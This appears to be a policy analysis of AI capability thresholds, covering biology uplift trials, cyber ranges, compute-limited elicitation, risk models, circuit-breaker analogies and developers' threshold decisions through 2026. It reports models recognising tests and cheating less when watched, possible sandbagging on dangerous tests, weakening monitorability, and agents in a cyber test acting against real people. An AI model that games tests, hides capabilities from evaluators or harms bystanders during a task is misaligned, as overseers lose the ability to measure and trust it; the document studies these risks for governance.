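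A developer may also run tests that cannot support its conclusion. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, distinguishes exploring what a model can do from finding the upper limit of its abilities. To find that limit, testers have to give the model harder and harder tasks until it fails. They can then make an "inability argument", that the model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. Painter warned that companies' public reports easily end up covering only exploration, and that inability arguments were becoming harder to make for almost every threat.

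### Tests that models now pass

The cheapest tests ask a model questions and compare its answers with those of experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models already outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting.

Models also pass tests that require practical work on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents three biology tasks, including designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory robots. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. In three laboratory checks, a robot running one model's scripts assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

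A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may still be unable to help anyone in a laboratory, where much depends on manual skill. Once every leading model passes, the test can no longer show which of them are dangerous.

### Trials with novices

A randomised uplift trial directly measures how much AI models help people. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the procedures, and they had to pick their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

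The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Other results were more favourable to the AI group. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

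The low completion rate limits what the trial can rule out. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 350 people in each group. Four successes in 77 are also consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 1% to 13%, so even a trial of this size could not show that novices with AI were below Karnofsky's example of a tripwire, a chance greater than 10%. The tasks were also only a stand-in, since they left out obtaining the materials and joining the steps together.

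Most earlier trials were much smaller. The table draws on a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

| Trial | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-planning exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | On paper | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic's trial, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | Trend towards uplift, but too few people to tell |
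| Biology tasks on a computer, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant uplift on the main measure |

The two largest trials used models of about the same generation, so better models do not explain why uplift was so much clearer on computer tasks. Manual skill probably explains some of the gap. Participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching it. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and more skilled AI users might have done better. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

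A later trial shows how a developer can read too much into weak evidence. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection tested whether its Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than a rival's model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help, though it acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and that the result was not statistically significant. A trial this small was unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect. With five people in each group, for example, if nobody succeeded without the model, at least four would have to succeed with it for the difference to be significant. Comparing two models also cannot show how much either one adds to an internet search.

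### Simulated networks and research tasks

Testers can measure hacking ability without human participants by letting a model attack a simulated network called a cyber range. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has built one range that imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, and another that imitates an industrial control system and takes 7. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computing power available to a model during the attack brought a roughly equal gain, and the researchers saw no plateau. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of Mythos Preview has since become the first model to complete both ranges.

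A cyber range resembles a real attack much more closely than a set of questions does, but nobody defends the network. A model that completes all 32 steps can take over a vulnerable company that isn't monitoring its systems, but it might still fail against a competent security team. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* therefore recommends tests with active defenders, and suggests that models may soon master the undefended ranges.

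When measuring how well AI can automate AI research, the choice of measure can matter more than the choice of task. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. The model describes each experiment, and the same separate AI agent always writes and runs the code, so the model's programming skill does not affect its score. At least two human experts attempted each of the eight tasks under the same conditions, and the best of their attempts became the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the experts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37).

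On that measure, the best models' ability has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. But when Jaffe and Sherburn scored the same runs by the quality of the final result, ignoring computing time, ability doubled every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Over a year, ability would grow 16-fold at the first rate and 1.8-fold at the second. A developer whose safeguards take eight months to build would have to start building them when models reached about a sixth of the dangerous level on the efficiency measure, or two-thirds of it on the quality measure. Neither measure is wrong, but a threshold written in terms of "research ability" would let the developer choose between them.

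Outside testers have so far left that choice to the developer. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Opus 5.5 before release and used five tasks to look for signs that the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. It stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold.

### Incomplete elicitation

A model's score also depends on how much computing power the tester allows. McFadyen and colleagues gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual budget, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On one set of medical questions, they raised the limit from the usual 16,000 tokens to 10 million. Larger budgets substantially raised scores in several fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics, and newer models made better use of them. A developer that tests every model on the same small budget may therefore underestimate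 each new model by more than the last.

McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods, so even their scores are a lower bound. They recommend reporting how the score changes with the computing budget. This would make it easier to match a test to a threat, because a government's hackers can afford far more computing power than an amateur. A threshold that doesn't specify the budget doesn't make clear which kind of attacker it is about.

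### Models that recognise a test

Testers who elicit a model's capabilities assume that it is trying to perform well. They can have another AI model review its actions and written reasoning for signs that it is not, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties this monitoring depends on are weakening.

Some models also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's measure of this counts only cases where a model's internal state suggests that it treated the situation as a test and made some substantive choice differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for the earlier Opus 5. It criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

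One informal experiment suggests that models can cheat much less when told that their behaviour is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they tended to cheat, then added a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, tests that models can easily recognise as tests could understate cheating about fivefold.

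These results concern how models behave rather than what they can do, which is what capability thresholds are based on. A capability test would fail in the same way if a model deliberately did badly on dangerous tasks whenever it suspected a test, but none of these results shows a model doing this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

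Testers could make tests more realistic, but this has its own dangers. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber test because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October. A regime that relies on one body's tests gets no new results during such a pause.

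### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it described its position as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Longer studies have also given ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time a study finishes.

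Anthropic has an interest in describing the evidence this way, because it cited the ambiguity as one reason for loosening its commitments. Still, Hong's trial fits the description well. It began in June 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. By then Anthropic had moved from Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, to Opus 4.6. A capability that doubles every four months would have doubled twice in those eight months.

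Some of this delay is avoidable, because the laboratory work took only eight weeks and the other six months came afterwards. A developer could arrange to see results confidentially within weeks, and could pay for a larger trial with a better chance of a clear answer. However, it could do little to shorten the time cells take to grow.

### Comparison with capital ratios and fish surveys

Older regimes also rely on poor indicators. Bank capital ratios fell too late in 2008, and ICES scientists disagreed about the mackerel limit for 2026. Regimes can still use noisy or disputed indicators, but AI tests have other problems.

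One problem is that tests of AI capabilities have no shared unit, whereas a bank supervisor can compare the capital ratios of any two banks. AI companies often use private tests, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that this makes it difficult for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

An AI model may behave differently when it is tested, even if the developer and the tester are both honest. Fisheries surveys don't have this problem, because fish don't suspect that they are being surveyed. Bank managers may well make their figures look better for an inspector, but the inspector can go through the accounts. Independent evaluators would reduce the AI developer's conflict of interest, but they could still misread a model that reacts to the test.

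AI test results also go out of date, and so do the tests themselves. A bank's capital ratio is soon outdated, but the supervisor can calculate it the same way next quarter. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February its estimate was 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models then substantially exceeded both trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* adds that without the testers' token limit, models would succeed so often that the estimate would become unreliable. An AI regime therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests, and each new test makes it more difficult to compare a model with its predecessors.

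### Acting on "cannot rule out"

A regime can still work with poor tests if it requires a response whenever the tests fail to rule out the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

This standard also gives developers a better reason to test well. A company that has to act only if tests prove danger benefits from running a small trial like Reflection's, which was very unlikely to find such proof. If the company must instead rule the danger out, it will still need all the safeguards after a small trial, but might not after a larger one.

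Filters do fairly little harm when they block something unnecessarily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the company chose a wider safety margin for cyber misuse and that its filters will block some benign requests. This annoys legitimate security researchers, but delaying a model for a year because nobody can prove it safe would do far more harm.

The standard also becomes less informative as tests lose their ability to rule out danger. Once no test can do so for any leading model, the safeguards apply to all of them. That may be a sensible minimum, but it doesn't tell a developer when to take the next step in a graduated response. Anthropic also found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading other companies and governments to act. In the same system card, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background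 make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. It held this judgement "with some uncertainty", so if any doubt were enough, the model would have crossed the higher threshold as well.

A developer could avoid that argument by stating beforehand what would count as ruling the danger out. For example, it could promise to act unless a trial's plausible range for the share of novices who succeed with the model's help was entirely below 10%. Hong's trial would not have met that standard, because its range extends to about 13%. If the group using AI had been about twice as large, with the same success rate, the trial would have narrowly met it.

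## Setting thresholds from risk models and expert judgement

American stock exchanges stop all trading when share prices fall far enough in a day. They adopted this rule, the market-wide circuit breaker, in 1988 and have adjusted it based on experience. Before 2020 it had stopped trading only once, in 1997, according to the law firm Sidley (2020). The exchanges decided that the early triggers were too low and loosened them. A later crash then failed to set off the breaker, and *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), by the exchange IEX, reports a consensus that it should have. In 2012 the exchanges tightened the thresholds to falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, measured on the S&P 500 instead of the Dow Jones.

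In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges wrote with advice from trading firms, concludes that the halts calmed the market. Quoted prices jumped around less once trading resumed, but on three of the four days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. Every 7% fall triggered a halt, so there was no similar fall without a halt to compare them with. The working group considered a first trigger of 5% but rejected it because of the industry's earlier experience with low triggers.

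In January 2016, China tried a stock market circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in either direction and for the rest of the day after a 7% move (Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, 2016). The market fell 7% on the first Monday and again that Thursday, when trading ended less than half an hour after it began. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Analysts quoted in Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) thought the two thresholds were too low and too close together, which would give investors a reason to rush to sell between the first halt and the second. The regulator denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but said it had done more harm than good.

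The American circuit breaker stopped trading on only five days in its first 32 years, so a regime can improve without firing often. But the exchanges could use decades of share prices to work out how often a proposed threshold would have stopped trading. AI developers have no such record. They apply a capability threshold a few times a year at most, each time to a different model. Customers soon complain about blocked requests if the threshold is too low, but nobody may notice that it is too high until someone uses a model in a catastrophic attack.

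### What a clean record can prove

If a developer releases n models, each with the same probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none does is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n releases without a catastrophe, the upper 95% bound on p is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

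The bound is about 30% for ten releases (26% by the exact formula) and 0.3% for 1,000. A developer that releases ten models a year would need a century to reach 1,000, and at that rate, a 0.3% risk per release would still mean a catastrophe about every 33 years on average. The rule also assumes that all releases are equally risky. If each model is more capable than the last, ten harmless releases are even weaker evidence about the eleventh.

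The same arithmetic applies to capability tests, where it is easy to overlook. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on a simulated network attack as below 5% because the model failed all ten attempts. Supporting that figure would take 59 straight failures.

The paper proposes that stronger safeguards should apply once a model's success rate on this test is distinguishable from zero in a number of trials fixed beforehand. In practice, one success is enough, because it shows that the rate is not zero. But a model with a true success rate of 5% has about a 60% chance of failing ten trials in a row, so a developer that can choose the number of trials partly sets the threshold.

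### Expected harm in dollars

Without a record of past crossings, developers can try to calculate how much harm a model would do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calculates annual harm as N × P × h, where N is the number of attacks attempted in a year, P is the probability that an attack succeeds, and h is the average harm when it does. It applies the formula to ten types of cybercrime, starting from an external estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year.

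One type covers ransomware and similar attacks on large companies. The paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, and 5,000 more if a developer offers the public a model as capable as Mythos Preview. If 60% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion.

The researchers acknowledge that most of these inputs are their own guesses. The 60% is Mythos Preview's success rate on the undefended simulated network. When they instead multiplied the chances of success at each stage of an attack, they got 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. They leave the sevenfold gap as an open question.

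The total also depends little on how good the model is at hacking. It would be $55.9 billion at GPT-5.5's 20% success rate and $49.9 billion for a model that never completed the attack, because nearly three-quarters of the headline figure comes from phishing and other low-skill crime. The paper uses a reference point of $1 billion a year, which comes from a California law that applies the figure to single incidents. All these totals are about fifty times that amount or more, so the calculation cannot show where on the hacking test the threshold belongs. The paper justifies its proposed threshold without the dollar figures, on the grounds that no model completed the attack before 2026.

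A sceptic could fairly call the $67.9 billion figure a guess stated too precisely. One reason to state it anyway is that people can then work out how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. This is a better defence than the usual one, which is that a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, and leaving the number unstated does not make it more accurate. The usual defence is true, but it overlooks that a stated number can look like a measurement.

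The risk model's estimate of harm from a public release would have to be 68 times too high for the true figure to be below $1 billion. If the developer admits only vetted customers, the estimate drops to $0.32 billion, but the true figure would exceed $1 billion if that estimate were just over three times too low. The lower estimate also depends on guesses about how well vetting keeps criminals out. The risk model therefore gives decent support for restricting access to a model like Mythos Preview, but very little for the claim that vetting would be enough. The risk model also leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. If those benefits cancelled three-quarters of the harm from low-skill crime, the total for a public release would still be $30.7 billion.

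The paper gives no number for biological weapons. Victims and insurers record cyberattacks, so researchers can eventually use data to correct a bad estimate, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody has usable figures for N, P or h. The paper divides a biological attack into six stages and finds that AI has helped most with planning and much less with the physical work. But the chance of completing a stage depends on how many ways there are to do it. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance that at least one works. Experts disagree about how many routes exist, and they can't settle the question from records of past attacks.

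A precise limit would not help much when the evidence is this weak. In one of Anthropic's uplift trials, participants scored 1.97 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4.5, just under a limit of 2 that the company had set in advance. The sample was small and Anthropic reported no margin of error, so the true figure could easily be above or below 2.

### Deciding first how much risk is too much

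The harm model's estimate has to be compared with a limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies and regulators state such limits, called risk thresholds, directly as a probability and severity of harm. A company would use its risk thresholds to help set its capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because it can test an AI model's capabilities more reliably than it can estimate risk.

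Other industries already set numerical limits on risk. In Britain's nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But industries and countries disagree about where to set such limits. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

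A regulator could use the ransomware figures to turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold. Suppose it will accept at most $1 billion a year in extra harm from these attacks, and each successful attack still costs $4 million. The highest acceptable success rate then depends on how many extra attacks the AI model would lead to.

| Extra attacks a year | Highest acceptable success rate | Straight test failures needed to show the model is below it |
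|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 5 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 59 |
| 50,000 | 0.5% | 598 |

A guess about how many criminals will use the model moves the capability threshold a hundredfold, and no test of the model can check that guess. A developer that wants a lenient threshold can assume few attacks. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the result they want with "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest having regulators check the estimates, or having separate assessors judge one step each, which would make it harder for anyone to steer the final figure.

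They also recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. For example, a company whose estimate exceeds the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. This seems right for estimates that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The main benefit of a risk threshold is that, before a company sees the estimate for its new model, it has to say how much risk it would accept. It can still skew the estimate, but it can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

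### What experts agreed on

Experts could supply some of the missing inputs, but the largest survey on AI thresholds did not collect them. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, of whom 166 took part in September and October 2024. The participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

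| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.23 |
| Thresholds should be expressed in numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
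| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as no release | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts were much surer about who should set and check thresholds than about what form thresholds should take. When asked whether thresholds should be numerical, 32% neither agreed nor disagreed. One participant in the consultation objected to risk thresholds, arguing that nobody knows, or can agree on, how to determine the probability.

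Private-sector participants were less keen on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold. Their average was 0.5, against 1.33 for everyone else. The overall average therefore depends partly on how many participants work for companies that might have to comply.

Schuett and colleagues note that they never asked directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so the survey may have implied that they are. The answers are also two years old, from before any model had completed the simulated network attack, though their age matters less for views on conflicts of interest than it would for estimates of danger. Schuett and colleagues also didn't ask where any threshold should be, so the results avoid false precision but can't be used to set one.

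A panel could estimate the chance of success at each stage of a biological attack, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends. Its organisers should publish the full spread of answers. If half the panel put a probability at 0.1% and half at 10%, the average would be about 5%, which nobody on the panel believes.

### Precursor capabilities

The people running a regime would have more experience to learn from if some of its triggers fired earlier and more often. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, proposes triggers based on "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. If a skill really is necessary, a model without it cannot do the dangerous thing. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), a summary from Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, recommends that developers tell government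 AI safety institutes about these skills as soon as they find them in a model, before releasing it.

The argument is much weaker when a model does have the skill. Planning an experiment may be necessary for making a biological weapon, but ordinary biologists do it too, so a trigger set at that level would fire for many harmless models. A skill may also turn out to be unnecessary if there is another way to get a weapon. A model that cannot design a virus, for example, might still help someone obtain an existing one.

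Pistillo wants standards bodies to agree on a common list of these skills, and addresses the objection that nobody understands AI capabilities well enough to write one. An international standard also usually takes about three years, during which a capability that doubles every four months would double nine times. Pistillo replies that companies could work through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to start with the parts they already agree on, and standards bodies could refine the list later. That would be faster, but it would let the companies write the first version of their own triggers.

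Early triggers would give developers practice. They would also let developers check, within months, their forecasts of how long a model takes to get from one skill to the next. However, a long series of harmless early crossings would not show that the final threshold is in the right place.

### Drills and near misses

A developer can also rehearse its response before a model crosses a threshold. American markets test their circuit breakers four times a year. In 2019 the exchanges prepared a drill for the day after a 20% fall and found that they had different plans for reopening. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the month of the four halts, and tested it that September. A 2022 rule filing with the SEC, the American securities regulator, included requirements that exchanges take part in every industry-wide test and submit an analysis with recommendations after any real halt.

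An AI developer could run a similar drill by giving its staff a made-up test result above the threshold and timing how long they took to restrict access, secure the weights and notify the authorities. The false-precision objection mostly doesn't apply here, because the developer would be measuring its own response time instead of guessing how criminals behave. If the drill took three weeks and the plan allowed two days, the developer would know it had to either respond faster or change the plan. But a drill cannot show whether the threshold itself is too high.

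Near misses can provide some evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Koessler and colleagues call for data on small-scale harm and near misses, such as when a filter fails to block a dangerous request but the user then abandons it. Turning such counts into a risk estimate requires guessing how often a near miss becomes a disaster. If one in 100 did, 20 near misses a year would mean a disaster about every five years. If one in 10,000 did, it would be about every 500 years. Seismologists can check such a ratio against past earthquakes, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check this one against.

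A rise in near misses can still be a useful warning without any conversion, provided the developer looks for them equally hard each year and allows for growth in use. Reviewing individual cases also helps. If a dangerous request got past every safeguard and only the user's lack of skill prevented harm, the developer learns that its safeguards failed, whatever the true ratio of near misses to disasters.

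## The record of AI thresholds from 2023 to 2026

In the first 20 months of Anthropic's policy, none of its models required stronger safeguards. Since May 2025, the leading developers have repeatedly had to decide whether a new model had crossed a threshold. The table lists the main episodes. Its last column shows whether each response followed from a written rule or was a new decision by the company, though the two are sometimes hard to tell apart.

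| Date | Developer | Threshold | Finding | Response | What drove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | Early-warning alerts for cyberattacks and weapons | Alerts reached, thresholds not | Faster work on safeguards | Rule |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Crossing not ruled out | ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Rule |
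| July 2025 | OpenAI | "High" in biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence of a crossing | "High" safeguards for ChatGPT Agent | Rule |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | "High" in cyber | Crossing not ruled out | "High" safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Rule |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Automating a junior researcher's work | Not crossed by Claude Opus 4.6, but hard to rule out | Report on sabotage risk | Separate earlier promise |
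| April 2026 | Anthropic | None for cyber | Large jump in hacking ability | Access to Claude Mythos Preview restricted | Fresh judgement |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | "Critical" in cyber | Crossed by GPT-6 Astra | Stronger safeguards, then broad release | Rule |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | Claude Opus 5.5 treated as crossing | ASL-3 safeguards kept | Rule |
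| November 2026 | Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Not crossed by Claude Mythos 5.2 | No extra safeguards due | Rule, resting on a judgement |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | None | No incident | Training delayed by at least six weeks | Fresh judgement |

### Safeguards adopted before anyone had proof

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was putting Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). Its policy required these safeguards if a model reached the weapons threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic said it had not yet made that determination for Opus 4, so the policy's wording seems to have made the safeguards compulsory, although the company described the step as proactive.

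Filters now checked users' requests and the model's answers and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related material. A bug bounty paid outsiders to find ways around them. To protect the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including early limits on how fast data could leave the computers that held them. A large model's weights are so big that stealing them over a slow connection would take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but they were still in place nine months later.

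Eight days before the announcement, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a state. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the weapons threat came from large numbers of people getting around the filters, and few employees would be able to steal the weights. That is a reasonable argument about novices, but the company eased the standard in the same month it had to meet it, without needing outside approval.

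Google DeepMind's framework adds an early-warning alert, which goes off before a model reaches a threshold so that the company can prepare. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company did not find that either model had crossed the threshold, but it sped up its work on safeguards. Of the triggers in the record, this alert comes closest to being set early enough to leave time to build safeguards.

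OpenAI first used its "High" rating for biology in July 2025, for ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks for users. The rating is for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but applied the rating's safeguards as a precaution.

The cyber rating came with more warning. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that one OpenAI model scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and a newer one scored 76% in November. By December the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of that level but expected a successor to reach it soon. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity.

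OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the finding unusually clearly. OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that did severe harm and identified three skills they all needed: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid discovery. It chose a test and a minimum score for each skill. A model that missed any of these scores was not High, but reaching all three would not prove that a model was. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that it had crossed the High threshold.

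GPT-5.2-Codex had failed on consistency. OpenAI tested this with 34 challenges and three attempts at each, and the two models scored 87% and 90%. If this test was decisive, the difference was about three attempts in 102, which could easily be chance. Any cut-off will have models just on either side of it, so this is a weak criticism of the rule, but it does mean that OpenAI had little evidence that one model was more dangerous than the other.

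The uncertainty also got lost quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026), while the system card said only that the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if it lacked those safeguards. Version 3.0 removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. The board approved the change unanimously, according to a TIME report summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

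Anthropic gave several reasons besides its argument that a company stopping alone may only let less careful rivals take the lead. In 2023 it had expected that crossing a threshold would yield evidence that persuaded others to act, and that governments would be helping by the time the hardest safeguards were required. Governments moved slowly, and the test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone. Anthropic also feared that it could not meet the old policy's higher requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that says security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". It could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

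Williams and Freund report a further reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). If announcing that a model has crossed a threshold could force a pause, the company has a strong motive not to announce it. EU governments under stricter fiscal rules tend to make more optimistic budget forecasts, which gives this some support. But the motive is a problem mainly because Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. It could have kept the promise to pause and let another organisation decide, if it could find a suitable one. Anthropic argues that there are no well-established organisations even for routine outside review of its risk reports.

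One threshold was much closer than the safeguards Anthropic discussed. Under the old policy, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would have required the company to make a formal case that it had contained the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one.

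The sabotage report probably covered much of what the formal case would have, so the practical loss may be small. But Anthropic had treated similar doubt about weapons as enough to activate its safeguards, and it did not do so here. The higher threshold has also been hard to define, and Anthropic reworded it in April and again in July.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to agree with much of it. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it and later used an escape clause, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last option. A company relying on the escape clause would have had reason to argue that its model added little marginal risk even if it added a lot. They also point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. It now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, Risk Reports that can cover models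 it uses only internally.

Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model that poses unacceptable risk, since a report admitting high risk will not draw as much attention as a pause would, and that other companies may copy the weaker promise without the reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They think it could have bound itself to less demanding measures, such as minimum spending on the roadmap or board approval before it deploys a model above a certain level.

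Harsher critics say that Anthropic broke its word. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, collects the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once told a doubter that the conditions under which the company committed to pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it was later tempted to abandon them. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on such assurances, and that withdrawing them makes future ones harder to trust.

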